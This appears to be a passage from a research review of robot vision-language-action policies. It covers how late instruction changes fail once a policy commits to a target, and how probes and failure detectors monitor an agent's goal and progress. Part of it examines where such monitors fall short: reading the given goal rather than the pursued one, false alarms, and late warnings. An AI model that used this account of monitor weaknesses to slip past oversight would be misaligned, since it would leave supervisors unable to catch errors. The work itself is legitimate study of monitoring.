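Li and colleagues also traced how the retrained policy used the new instruction. They added a special token to π0.5 and trained it to attend to the bowl that the instruction named. In one version, the instruction could reach the action expert only through this token, and hiding the token at the switch reduced success from 95% to zero in development trials. In another version, the action expert also received the words directly. The token still pointed to the right bowl, but the policy succeeded in 93.8% of trials without it. When the researchers combined the old words with a token for the new bowl, the robot always went to the old bowl, even though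 the token clearly represented the new one.

Some of the remaining failures had a physical cause. In 35% to 55% of the trials in which the retrained policies froze, the arm's elbow was fully extended at the switch, and the arm could not return from that posture in time. This never happened in a successful trial. A failure to follow an instruction can therefore result more from the arm's position than from the network's use of language.

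Training on contrasting examples does not always make a policy follow an instruction. *DeRail* fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 50 ordinary demonstrations and 100 short demonstrations of the instruction "remain still", which started from arm positions across the workspace. When the researchers gave this instruction partway through 50 runs, the arm kept moving every time. The gripper travelled 7.9 centimetres on average over the next 20 steps, and after 100 steps it was at least 10 centimetres away in every run. The new examples penalised the policy for moving when told to "remain still" in many positions, but they may have been too few, or too unlike the middle of a real task, to change its behaviour there.

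### Moving the arm instead of changing the words

Li and colleagues also tested their explanation by leaving the policy unchanged and moving the robot. If the execution state determines the task, an arm moved close to the cabinet bowl should fetch that bowl.

The Wormhole method keeps a record of successful runs of each task. When the instruction changes, it searches the recorded runs of the new task for positions the arm passed through at least ten steps before the gripper closed. It favours positions that would let the robot finish soonest, including the time needed to reach them. A simple controller opens the gripper, lifts the arm and moves it to the chosen position, and the policy then takes over with the new instruction. Wormhole chooses the position using optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of points with the smallest total penalty, but a plain weighted average of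 the recorded positions gave almost the same result.

Wormhole raised success on switches between steps 12 and 42 from 1.2% to 93.1% for π0.5 and from 0% to 93.1% for π0. Across all the methods Li and colleagues tried, success depended strongly on where the arm was when the policy resumed control. For π0.5, the success rate was 87.7% when the gripper was within 3 centimetres of a normal approach to the new bowl and 3.4% when it was more than 15 centimetres away.

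The stage of the task also mattered. When the method could also choose positions from after the grasp, the arm reached positions where it would normally be carrying the bowl, but its gripper was empty. The policy then froze in 98.8% of trials.

These results don't prove that the state alone selects the task, because the policy also received the new instruction after the move. A stricter test would move the arm to the cabinet bowl and keep the word "stove" in the instruction. *DeRail* ran a similar test on the original OpenVLA-OFT. It let the policy work on one of three tasks for 25 steps, shifted the gripper by up to 3 centimetres, and replaced the instruction with "remain still". The policy still completed the original task in 88% to 100% of trials, although its input no longer named that task.

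Moving the arm back to its initial pose also restores the instruction's control. With a scripted return, π0.5 followed the new instruction after 90% of switches and π0 after 83.8%, even though more time had passed than in a run without the return. The loss of control therefore depends on the robot's situation and not on the number of steps since the start.

The CALVIN trials in *DeRail* also support this. The researchers started the robot partway towards one object and gave the policy a single instruction, for a different task. π0.5 succeeded in 23.3% of trials from the earliest starting states and 0.8% from the latest. The policy received no instruction for the first object in these trials, so memory of an earlier goal could not have caused the failures.

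"The instruction selects the bowl until about step 10" is therefore a convenient description of one set of runs. A more accurate claim would be state-indexed, based on the situations in which the instruction selects the bowl rather than the step number.

### When the scene already gives the task away

In some scenes, the instruction has little effect on which object the robot goes to at any point in the run. When Jiang and colleagues changed the requested object before the run began, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 usually still went to the object that had been the target in training, even though probes could identify the new target almost perfectly. Two world-action models did the same, with FastWAM going to the requested object in 0.5% of trials and LingBot-VA in 1.8%. On physical robots, π0.5 went to the requested object in 10.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 4.2%.

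These failures fit the argument about training data. In LIBERO's Object suite, each scene normally occurs with one target, so the first image identifies the task and almost the whole episode lies in the committed region. The failures cannot result from a commitment that develops during the reach, because the policy receives the changed instruction before the arm moves.

Li and colleagues saw both patterns in one scene from that suite. π0.5 followed a change of instruction from the alphabet soup to the salad dressing in 10 of 10 trials when the change came at the start, 7 of 10 at step 8 and 1 of 10 at step 16. It followed the opposite change in only 1 of 10 trials, even at the start.

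*DeRail* supports the same conclusion with a comparison across suites. It replaced the whole instruction with "remain still" from the first step and counted how often the robot completed the original task. OpenVLA-OFT did so in 96.2% of runs in the Object suite but only 9.2% in the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene. For π0.5, the figures were 66.6% and 12.8%.

Jiang and colleagues also examined how fine-tuning changed π0.5's internal representation of the instruction. Before fine-tuning on the Object suite, activations grouped clearly by the instruction's target. Afterwards, activations in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene, although a probe could still identify the target from them. We would expect this if the scene had become the more useful cue, but the analysis doesn't show that the change caused the robot to choose the wrong object.

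A claim about these policies would therefore need to specify the task setting as well as the time. For example, the target word controls the early reach in the two-bowl kitchen but mostly doesn't in the Object suite, even though a probe would decode the target in both.

### Changes to the scene or the robot

An instruction is only one of the things that can change during a run. A camera may move, or someone may push the object aside. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, tested whether such changes do more harm when they come in the middle of a movement. The benchmark uses chains of five instructions, and each case introduces one change during one of them. The policy goes through three runs, which are identical until that instruction begins:

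- Base has no change.
- Pre has the change in place from the start of the instruction.
- Mid has the same change, but it arrives while the robot is moving.

The total effect on success then splits into two parts:

Mid − Base = (Pre − Base) + (Mid − Pre)

Comparing Mid with Base alone would combine the effect of working in the changed world with the effect of when the change came. Across ten policies and eight kinds of change, average success was 69.9% in Base, 60.5% in Pre and 63.0% in Mid, so on average a change lowered success slightly less when it came late.

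Changes to what the robot saw, such as camera shifts, image noise and new lighting, lowered performance by 5.4 percentage points less when they began in the middle of a movement than when they were present from the start. Pakdamansavoji found no clear effect of timing for changes to the position of objects or to the robot itself (−0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 0.9).

A robot that has nearly reached its target has less of the task left to complete with a poor view. To test this explanation, Pakdamansavoji kept the changed view but moved the arm back to its position at the start of the instruction and erased what the policy had stored since then. Every policy then did worse than in Mid, by 3.0 to 20.4 points. Three policies matched Pre within the margin set in advance. Most of the others fell below Pre, largely because the rewound run had fewer steps left. As with the scripted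 return in the two-bowl kitchen, the robot's state explains more than the timing of the change.

Policies that hardly respond to a new instruction mid-reach can still respond to new images. After the target object moved, the gripper turned towards its new position within a few steps, in both failed and successful runs. The gripper passed through the old position in only 27 of 150 failed runs. The policy was still using the object's location during a part of the task when, in other experiments, the instruction no longer determined which object the robot would fetch.

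A change could also make the next instruction in the chain harder to complete. Among cases where a policy completed the affected instruction in both Base and Mid, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one after the change. The drop was about the same in Pre, so it probably came from the lasting change to the world rather than the interruption.

Revised instructions were the only kind of change that did more harm in the middle of a movement than at the start. They lowered success by 9.4 points more when they came mid-movement (95% interval 3.6 to 16.4). This analysis was exploratory and covered only 230 cases. The effect was not statistically significant for any single policy, but its direction agrees with the experiments on switched instructions.

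## Monitoring an agent's goal in the middle of a task

Someone supervising a robot may want to know its goal before it finishes acting. That could mean the goal a person gave it or the goal its current movement serves, and the two can differ once a policy stops acting on its instruction. The supervisor may also want to know how far the task has advanced and whether it is about to fail. A monitor can measure any one of these four things correctly and still measure the others incorrectly or not measure them at all.

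Suppose a person in the two-bowl kitchen changes "stove" to "cabinet" mid-reach, and the arm carries on towards the stove. The given goal is now the cabinet bowl, but the pursued goal is still the stove bowl. Progress is normal for the old task and zero for the new one. A failure detector trained on dropped objects and stalled arms would miss this error, because the arm is moving smoothly towards a bowl. If the gripper instead closes beside the bowl and travels to the plate empty, the given and pursued goals agree but failure is likely. At step 0, before the arm has moved, only the given goal is easy to read.

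A policy's goal can also be hard to describe. Bhardwaj and colleagues swapped the positions of two fruits without changing the instruction. In 15 of 18 episodes, π0.5 reached for the place where the requested fruit had been. A monitor that reported the fruit as the goal would have been wrong, since the policy was effectively pursuing a location. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a policy chose the wrong object but followed it when it was moved. The same paper found that altered instructions in LIBERO's Goal suite often led to some other familiar task. A "prefix readout" matched to the scene identified the task the robot carried out in 34 of 45 cases, while the wording of the instruction identified it in 22.

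### A probe for task progress

Bhardwaj and colleagues based their monitor on their task-progress probe for π0.5, the one that explained 95% of the variance but hardly responded when the instruction changed. The probe reads the backbone's first layer in a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on VLABench with 500 demonstrations of each of ten tasks.

Task progress is easier to read from the policy's activations than from its raw observations. On one task, a probe on π0.5's activations explained 81% of the variance in progress on test runs outside the training distribution, while a linear probe on the raw observations gave estimates far outside the possible range. Robot training seems to matter more than fine-tuning, because probes did about as well on π0.5 before fine-tuning as after it, and clearly worse on the original vision-language model. Probes trained on three tasks transferred unevenly to the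 others, explaining 37% of the variance on average, and some combinations of training tasks gave worse estimates than a constant guess.

To make a probe respond to the instruction, Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained it at layer 10. They paired each activation with one for the same images and a swapped instruction, and labelled the swapped case as having the whole task left. They penalised the probe if its two outputs were too close, and increased the required gap during training. The new probe indicated almost no progress under a swapped instruction, but it explained only 33% of the variance on ordinary runs. This was partly because less progress information can be read from layer 10, and partly because the labels for swapped instructions only roughly approximated true progress.

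In effect, the retrained probe estimates whether the movement on camera serves the current instruction. A monitor could use this, because when Bhardwaj and colleagues swapped the requested fruit in live runs, the policy still reached for the original one in 10 of 10 episodes. But the probe can't give a warning at the start, when the whole task remains to be done under either instruction. Its outputs for the two instructions separate only as the arm advances, and by then a new instruction may no longer redirect the robot. The test also paired swapped instructions with recorded movements and did not include a live run in which the instruction changed midway.

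Steering with the first-layer probe failed when Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted its reading by a fifth of the task. But a monitor can use a signal that doesn't control the robot, as long as the signal changes when something goes wrong.

### From progress to an alarm

A robot in trouble often stops advancing. Bhardwaj and colleagues' detector therefore compares the progress reading with the progress that a normal run would have made by then:

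V(t) = τ(t) − (1 − t/T)

where τ(t) is the probe's estimate of the fraction remaining at step t, and T is the usual completion time for the task. The detector raises an alarm when V exceeds a threshold. If a task usually takes 100 steps and the robot gets stuck at step 40, τ stays at 0.6 while the expected fraction keeps falling. With a threshold of 0.2, the alarm comes just after step 60. The detector is therefore always somewhat late, and a robot that pauses for more than 20 steps and then succeeds sets it off too.

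They tested the detector by adding noise, colour shifts, blur or black patches to the camera images a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a run. One of the baselines was the detector from *SAFE* (2025), a small network that learns from examples of good and bad runs. The others measured how unusual an activation was compared with those from ordinary runs. The scores below are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "New" means that the baselines' training data did not include those tasks or disturbances:

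| Detector | New tasks, single query | New tasks, whole run | New disturbances, single query | New disturbances, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.871 | 0.960 |
| SAFE, feedforward | 0.935 | 0.917 | 0.844 | 0.894 |
| SAFE, recurrent | 0.849 | 0.838 | 0.641 | 0.857 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.859 | 0.719 | – | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.796 | 0.778 | – | – |

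The feedforward version of SAFE was better on new tasks, while the progress detector was better on new kinds of disturbance, although it was trained on no disturbed runs. Each run's score is its highest reading, which helped the progress detector when single readings were noisy. For single queries, the progress detector's AUC was 0.994 for blur but 0.750 for colour shifts, which may leave enough of the scene visible for the policy to keep making progress.

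The experiment does not fully separate the effect of a stalled task from the effect of a blurred image. Blurring the camera view changes the probe's input as well as the robot's behaviour, so the reading could stop falling even if the arm were still advancing. A better test would block the arm or fix the object to the table and leave the images clean.

The detector also uses the first-layer probe, which hardly responds to the instruction. The detector would probably have indicated normal progress in the fruit experiment, where the robot confidently fetched the wrong fruit. The layer-10 probe might detect the mismatch, but Bhardwaj and colleagues did not use it as an alarm.

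### Predicting failure early enough

SAFE predicts failure from the activations in a policy's final layer. It learns from whole runs labelled as successes or failures, without labels for when a run went wrong. Training therefore raises the failure score at every step of a failed run, including steps before any mistake. On tasks outside the training set, its two versions reached average AUCs of 0.78 and 0.77 across four combinations of policy and simulator, compared with 0.74 for the best baseline.

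SAFE's alarm threshold varies with time. In the feedforward version, the score is a running total that can only rise, so a fixed threshold would be too lenient early in a run or too strict later. SAFE uses conformal prediction to set the threshold at each step from the scores of successful runs at the same step. If the user accepts a 10% false-alarm rate, at most 10% of successful runs should ever cross the threshold. This guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

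In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data of the failure detector SAFE, then tested it under further changes. With π0, the added runs raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.71 to 0.75 in simulation and from 0.41 to 0.54 on a physical robot. But always predicting failure would have scored 0.73 on the physical robot, so neither version of the detector would have been much use there, on average across the settings they tried.

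An alarm also has to come early enough for someone to act. *SAFE* compares its alarm times with the times when people judged that a run had failed, and finds that it can detect failures early, possibly before they happen. In its examples from a physical robot, however, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured warning time against a point of no return. They saved simulator states from OpenVLA's runs on LIBERO's long tasks, restarted the policy several times from each, and estimated how often it could still succeed. The point of no return is the moment after which this estimate stays at or below 10%. They fitted a separate failure predictor at each time step, using SAE features averaged over the last 40 steps, and raised an alarm after two consecutive readings above a threshold:

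| Threshold for predicted failure | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures detected before the point of no return | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

OpenVLA succeeded in only about half of these runs. If a better policy succeeded 90% of the time and the detector's rates at the middle threshold stayed the same, 100 runs would produce about 22 false alarms and 5 or 6 timely warnings, so only about one alarm in five would be worth acting on. The results also rest on just 35 failed runs. Before the point of no return, the SAE features gave an AUC of 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.79.

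High accuracy on single steps can also be misleading. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a probe to recognise the steps just before a failure when something blocked part of the camera view. Its AUC was 0.972 within failed runs, but it raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode in undisturbed runs. It had learned to locate the failure within a run that was already going to fail, which is easier than predicting whether a run will fail.

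In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla (2026) looked for signals that are easier to interpret by training probes on π0.5's action expert to read the direction of the next movement and the state of the gripper. The direction probe's confidence was the strongest predictor of failure, and gripper probes were weaker. Probes trained on random labels did worse, so the signal depends on actual information about movement. But Yang and Mokalla summarised each signal over an episode, so their results don't show how early a warning could come.

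### Decoding a change of mind

Neuroscientists have tried to decode an animal's goal before it moves, while the goal can still change. In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015) showed two monkeys a pair of targets behind virtual barriers. The barriers blocked one target on forced trials but left both within reach, for the same reward, on free trials. The researchers trained a linear decoder on forced trials, where they knew which reach the monkey had to prepare, and then applied it to free trials. In the larger data sets, the decoder correctly predicted the free choice shortly before movement in 96% of trials for one monkey and 88% for the other.

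On 13% of free trials, the decoded choice clearly pointed to one target and then switched to the other, although nothing on the screen had changed. This happened on only 2% of forced trials. No behaviour directly confirms such a switch, since the monkey keeps still throughout, so Kaufman and colleagues needed other evidence that the early readings were real:

- They varied the delay at random. When the go cue came early, the monkey had to act on its current plan, and the decoder's accuracy levelled off 200 to 250 milliseconds after the targets appeared.
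- On some free trials, a barrier moved and blocked one target. The decoded choice swung to the other side on about half of these trials, as it should if the monkey had already chosen the blocked target half the time.
- When the barrier moved at about the time of the go cue, one monkey reacted 68 milliseconds later if the decoder had indicated the blocked target. The difference was 24 milliseconds in the other monkey and not statistically significant.

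Decoding an agent's goal does not necessarily reveal whether the agent is about to act on it. When a second target became available at the last moment, the monkey sometimes ignored it but started its reach late, yet the decoded choice stayed stable on all of these slow trials. The monkey was apparently hesitating to carry out a plan that had not changed.

In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) could check a prediction of a monkey's choice as soon as they made it. Two monkeys watched moving dots and reported whether the dots moved left or right. Every 10 milliseconds, a decoder converted recent activity in the motor and premotor cortex into the log odds of a rightward choice. A value of 3, for example, corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95%. When the value reached a preset level, the computer stopped the dots and the monkey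 had to answer at once. The observed choice frequencies differed from the predicted probabilities by less than 2 percentage points on average in both monkeys.

They then stopped the dots just after the decoded choice had changed sides, and collected 2,712 changes of mind. As in earlier behavioural studies, changes were more common early in the trial and when the motion was weak, and corrected mistakes more often than they caused them. The readings were less reliable here for one monkey, whose choices differed from the predicted probabilities by 9.3 points on average.

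Peixoto and colleagues also added brief pulses of extra motion. A pulse changed the monkey's choice less when the decoded preference was already strong and when it came later in the trial, and each effect held after they controlled for the other. Like the robot policies, the monkeys became less responsive to new information as they committed to a choice. The decoder's output remained informative after commitment because it tracked the monkey's own choice, but a probe that reads a robot's instruction may not be informative at that stage.

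### An accurate reading of the wrong goal

A hypothetical monitor for the two-bowl kitchen shows how large this difference could be. A researcher trains a probe on the first frames of ordinary runs and labels each frame with the bowl the robot later fetched. The robot always fetched the bowl named in the instruction, so the labels match both the given goal and the pursued goal. Only the words distinguish the tasks in the first frames, so the probe learns to detect the instruction's wording. Suppose it identifies the current instruction 98% of the time at every step, including after the instruction changes.

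The researcher now changes the instruction during some runs. If the change comes before commitment, the robot fetches the new bowl in 95% of runs and the old one in 5%. If it comes after commitment, the robot fetches the new bowl in 2% and the old one in 98%. Assuming that the probe's errors are independent of the robot's behaviour, its output matches the bowl that the robot fetches at these rates:

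Before commitment: 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93%

After commitment: 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 4%

The probe is 98% accurate about the instruction in both cases. A test made up mostly of ordinary runs would not reveal the problem. With 900 ordinary runs, 50 early changes and 50 late ones, the probe's output would match the robot's behaviour in about 931 of 1,000 runs.

Suppose the researcher adds a second probe that reads which bowl the arm is approaching, also with 98% accuracy once the arm is on its way. After a late change that the robot ignores, the probes disagree 96% of the time, so disagreement is a good sign that the robot is pursuing the old goal. In an ordinary run, they disagree by mistake at 4% of queries. But over 40 queries with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 80%. Requiring two disagreements in a row reduces that chance to about 6%. Real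 errors would probably repeat from one query to the next because the images change little, so requiring two in a row would help less.

The example leaves out runs in which the robot fetches neither bowl. In Li and colleagues' tests, π0.5 froze after 27% of the switches between steps 12 and 42. A monitor that must name one of the two bowls would have no correct answer in those runs.

### Rules for designing a monitor

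It makes sense to test a single probe across all phases of a task first and to split it by phase only where it fails. Peixoto and colleagues used separate decoders for three periods of the trial, and the separate distance codes in MolmoBot suggest that some robot monitors would also need more than one. But Kaufman and colleagues' single decoder worked throughout the delay, and *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields* found that neurons in a rat's frontal cortex encoded evidence in the same way before and after changes of mind. A single decoder's output is also easier to interpret, because it changes only when the activity changes. With several decoders, the output may jump at a phase boundary only because the monitor has switched decoders.

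Calibrating by time is a poor substitute for calibrating by phase if runs differ in speed. SAFE compares step 80 of a new run with step 80 of earlier ones. If the robot took 30 steps longer than usual to reach the object, the detector may be comparing its grasp with the transport phase of earlier runs. Thresholds tied to phases could avoid this, but neither *SAFE* nor Rogers and colleagues tested them, and errors in detecting the phase would cause other problems.

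**Checks should happen while a correction can still work.** By the third query in the two-bowl kitchen, the policies followed about half of the new instructions or fewer, so a monitor has very few readings before the choice of bowl is settled. The destination can still be changed for longer, so it deserves its own check before transport. Judging commitment from the arm's position alone is risky. Li and colleagues' relocation method skips the move if the arm already seems to be on a suitable approach to the new object. For one change from a wine bottle to a bowl, the two approaches overlapped, and the method left the arm where it was in 14 of 16 trials. The policy then froze in 12 of them.

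A late warning can still be useful if the supervisor can do more than change the instruction. Even after the gripper had closed on the old bowl, relocating the arm led to success in 86% of trials for π0.5 and 91% for π0. Rogers and colleagues' point of no return likewise applies only if the same policy continues without help, so a person or another controller might still rescue the task after that point.

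It helps to check the planned action as well as the instruction. In a single run of π0.5 reported by Li and colleagues, the planned movements for the two instructions led to different bowls at step 0. At step 30, "cabinet" still received more attention than any other word in the new instruction, but all 16 movements sampled under that instruction led to the stove bowl. The sampling took 901 milliseconds, compared with 102 for an ordinary query, so it is better suited to a check after each new instruction than to constant monitoring.

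The planned action covers only about a second, so it can give limited warning. While the robot is reaching, the action may show which bowl it will pick up but not where it will put it. A monitor also needs the instruction to check whether the bowl is the right one. The timing of a reading matters even within a single decision. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probes a grid-world agent for its distance from the goal and its planned actions, before and after it reasons, and compares these readings with what it does.

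Researchers can validate a monitor by intervening. In ordinary runs, the given and pursued goals are the same, so those runs can't show which one the monitor reads. Changing the instruction midway separates the two goals, much as Kaufman and colleagues' moving barriers separated an old plan from a new one. In a simulator, researchers could also run a version of Peixoto and colleagues' test by saving the state at the moment of a reading and letting the policy continue from it many times. If the monitor gives the stove bowl a probability of 90%, the robot should fetch that bowl in about 90% of the continuations.

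Editing the activations tests the stronger claim that the policy uses the signal. Grant and colleagues' injections suggest that activity late in the action expert would pass this test. Bhardwaj and colleagues' first-layer progress signal did not pass, but their detector still worked, so a signal can be good enough for an alarm without passing. But if the policy doesn't use the signal, further training or a new kind of scene could change the signal without changing the robot's behaviour, and the monitor would need checking again.

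## Should a claim about representation say when it holds?

Many researchers assume that a network represents a given thing in the same way throughout a sequence of inputs and in every context. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for reading and editing activations, lists both assumptions as common and warns that the methods work less well where these assumptions are false.

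"π0.5 represents the target bowl" is an unindexed claim because it gives no time or situation. "π0.5 represents the target bowl until about step 10" is time-indexed. "π0.5 represents the target bowl while the arm's position does not yet reveal the task" is state-indexed.

A claim about a phase can refer to a time or a state. In the MolmoBot study, transport began whenever the object rose, so "during transport" roughly describes the robot's situation, even though it sounds like a time. The same is true of any phase defined by events. The choice between time and state therefore matters most for claims that rely on step numbers.

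### Does representing something require using it?

According to work in philosophy and neuroscience, a system represents something only if it uses the information. A robot policy may use a piece of information in one part of an episode and not in another, and the experiments with switched instructions support this. A claim that the policy represents the information is therefore incomplete until it specifies the part of the episode.

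In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that brain activity probably represents whatever a researcher can decode from it. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Decoding accuracy is a poor guide to this role. In one brain-imaging study they cite, a classifier for visual motion was right 86% of the time using activity from the primary visual cortex, but only 65% using activity from V5/MT, an area specialised for motion. A classifier's failure is also poor evidence that a brain area does not represent something. Neurons in part of the monkey's face-processing system strongly represent whose face the monkey is looking at, but researchers could not decode this from brain images of the same area.

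Ritchie and colleagues include King and Dehaene's temporal generalisation among the methods people interpret using the dictum. Even if one classifier can decode information over a long period, the brain may use that information for only a small part of that time.

Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022), in *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*, also require more than correlation. They argue that a representation must have a characteristic effect on behaviour, and that this behaviour must serve a purpose. Penn Today's *defining neural representation* gives the example of neurons that fire when a mouse sees a predator. Their activity makes the mouse run away, which helps it survive.

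*A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) gives an earlier version of the account, which adds the condition that the behaviour should not occur without the representation. In the two-bowl kitchen, information from the word "stove" meets this condition at step 0, when nothing else distinguishes the tasks. Once the arm's position also reveals the task, removing the "stove" information may not change which bowl the robot fetches. The same information would then count as a representation early in the run but not later.

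This condition is probably too strict. If a policy relied on both the words and the images, and either was enough, removing either one alone would change nothing, so neither would count. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, allows for such backups. Shea's test is to strengthen or weaken the correlation between an internal state and a condition in the world, and see whether the system succeeds more or less often. Shea treats the result as fallible evidence, partly because a backup can keep performance from falling.

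Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) gives the account that is easiest to apply to phases. It sets three criteria for representation: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and an activation can misrepresent the property. To test whether the system uses the information, a researcher edits the activations so that every plausible probe predicts the property with less confidence, leaves them otherwise unchanged, and checks whether performance gets worse.

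On Harding's account, a representation belongs to the pattern of activations over a whole set of inputs, D. A researcher could run the test with only inputs from the reach in D, then repeat it with inputs from transport. Harding does not discuss phases, but if the policy used the information only during the reach, the two tests would give different results.

### Information that is idle for a while

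None of these accounts clearly requires a system to use the information whenever it represents something. Shea considers an experiment by Mante and colleagues in which monkeys watched moving dots of two colours. A cue indicated whether to respond to the main colour or the main direction of motion. Activity in the prefrontal cortex varied along one dimension with colour and along another with motion. On motion trials the colour information was still present, but it had little or no effect on the monkey's choice.

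Shea rejects the conclusion that the monkeys represented colour only on colour trials, because it overlooks the effect that the same states have when colour matters. His account ties content to explaining how the system performs its tasks, and the colour dimension is part of that explanation even if it is unused on half of the trials.

By the same reasoning, a policy could still represent "stove bowl" during transport, even though the information doesn't affect the arm then. But this reasoning applies only if the policy uses the same code in both phases, as the monkeys apparently did for colour. If the policy uses a separate code for the target during transport, and that code doesn't affect the robot's behaviour in any situation, the information in it is merely decodable.

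A researcher could test this by fitting a probe during the reach and checking whether it still works during transport. Editing the probe's direction during the reach should then change the arm's course. The researcher could also make the bowl slip during transport and see whether the same representation guides the arm back to the right bowl.

The argument for stating when a claim holds therefore succeeds for claims about use, but not for every claim about representation. A researcher can avoid the dispute by making two separate claims, for example that the target's identity can be decoded in the same form throughout the task, and that it guides the arm only during the reach.

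### The same input at different times

Even where a claim needs an index, time may be the wrong one. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes how the state of the world, z, produces an input x, which the network turns into an activation a:

x = g(z), a = f(x)

For a policy without memory, x is everything that the network receives in one query, including the instruction. The step number t is not part of f. If the same x occurs at step 20 and at step 90, the activation is the same, every probe gives the same reading, and a given edit has the same effect on the planned actions. In terms of uncertainty,

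H(a | x, t) = H(a | x)

so the time adds nothing once we know the input. The action expert's random starting numbers don't change this, because their distribution doesn't depend on the step.

In recorded runs, activations change with time because the inputs change. Suppose a policy receives one frame at a time, and the word "stove" can redirect the arm only near its starting position, which the arm leaves at step 10. A researcher might report that the word matters until step 10. If the robot moved at half speed, the word would matter until step 20, even though the network was the same. The claim that the word matters while the arm is near its starting position would be correct at both speeds.

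The input can itself contain information about time, such as MolmoBot's earlier frame or the time stamps that some policies receive.

Runs with identical inputs can also have different outcomes. Suppose the bowl is inside a closed drawer in one run and missing in another, but the camera images are the same. The policy plans the same actions in both runs, but only the first can succeed. An edit that makes the robot open the drawer could determine whether the first run succeeds, but it would be useless in the second. The input is therefore enough to specify when a claim about planned actions holds, but for a claim about success, a researcher also has to consider parts of the world that the robot can't see and the number of steps left.

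For a policy with memory, the formula becomes

a = f(x, h)

where h is what the policy has kept from earlier queries. Two identical inputs can now produce different activations. One could count h as part of the state and still make a state-indexed claim. But such a claim is harder to use, because h is hidden from anyone watching the robot, and its contents may be what the researcher is trying to discover. "After the first failed grasp" may be a more practical index.

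An experiment could show which index such a policy needs. In a simulator, a researcher brings the open gripper to the same place above the bowl in three runs:

- In run A, the robot gets there on its first attempt, at step 40.
- In run B, it gets there on its first attempt after a long pause, at step 90.
- In run C, it gets there on its second attempt after dropping the bowl, at step 90.

The researcher then gives the network identical images, joint readings and instructions in all three runs, and compares the probe readings and the effects of edits:

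| What matters besides the current input | A compared with B | B compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same | Same |
| Time elapsed | Different | Same |
| Earlier events, such as the drop | Same | Different |

If B and C differ, the researcher can copy the memory from C into B and see whether the robot behaves as if it had already dropped the bowl. A policy without memory must give the result in the top row, so any difference would mean that the inputs did not match.

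Some existing results come close to this design. Li and colleagues scripted the arm's return, which gave π0 and π0.5 a familiar scene at a later time, and the instruction worked again. Zhang and An's experiments with pauses showed that history can matter to a policy with memory.

Some claims are about a stretch of a run rather than a single moment. Zhou and colleagues point out that an SAE feature can have similar average activity in successful and failed runs but rise and fall differently in each. Neither a step number nor a single input is enough to describe that pattern.

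### How general should a claim be?

Limiting a claim about representation to one phase of a task can also make it less useful. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that Harding's account ties representations too closely to particular tasks. Someone with a map of Toronto can use it to travel between any two points in the city, so having the map explains many journeys, not just the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Similarly, a single code for the target might explain both how a robot reaches for a bowl and how it goes back for the bowl after a slip. Separate claims about each phase would then hide the fact that both actions depend on the same code.

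Yetman instead ties representation to robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. These conditions are jointly sufficient, and none of them specifies a time.

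The argument from generality is convincing when there is only one code. MolmoBot may have a single code for contact, since the same probe still worked when the researchers made contact happen early. But it has separate codes for long and short distances. Although "MolmoBot represents distance" is true of both, readers could not tell from it that a probe for one range may fail in the other.

A claim that doesn't say when it holds also needs tests with changed instructions, moved objects and unexpected contact, because ordinary rollouts may never reach the situations in which a representation fails. Yetman describes a similar case, a map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who stays on the highways does just as well with it as with an accurate map.

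At the other extreme, an index can be so narrow that the claim can't be tested on the data it covers. "At step 12 of this run, the network represents the stove bowl" covers only one activation. Harding notes that a single activation carries no information by itself, since a quantity that never varies can't be informative about anything else. To test the claim, a researcher needs comparable moments from other runs, including some in which the target is the cabinet bowl.

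A narrow index can also hide errors. Harding requires that a representation can be wrong, and so do Baker and colleagues. When MolmoBot's arm stopped during the reach, its phase code shifted towards "grasp". If a researcher then limited the claim to runs without pauses, the claim would no longer cover this error, but the policy would still make it.

Dividing a run into many windows makes it easier to find a favourable result by chance. A researcher who tests five phases at four layers runs 20 tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Each test also has less data, since splitting 1,000 activations evenly among 20 windows leaves 50 for each. Choosing the windows in advance and confirming the result on new runs both help.

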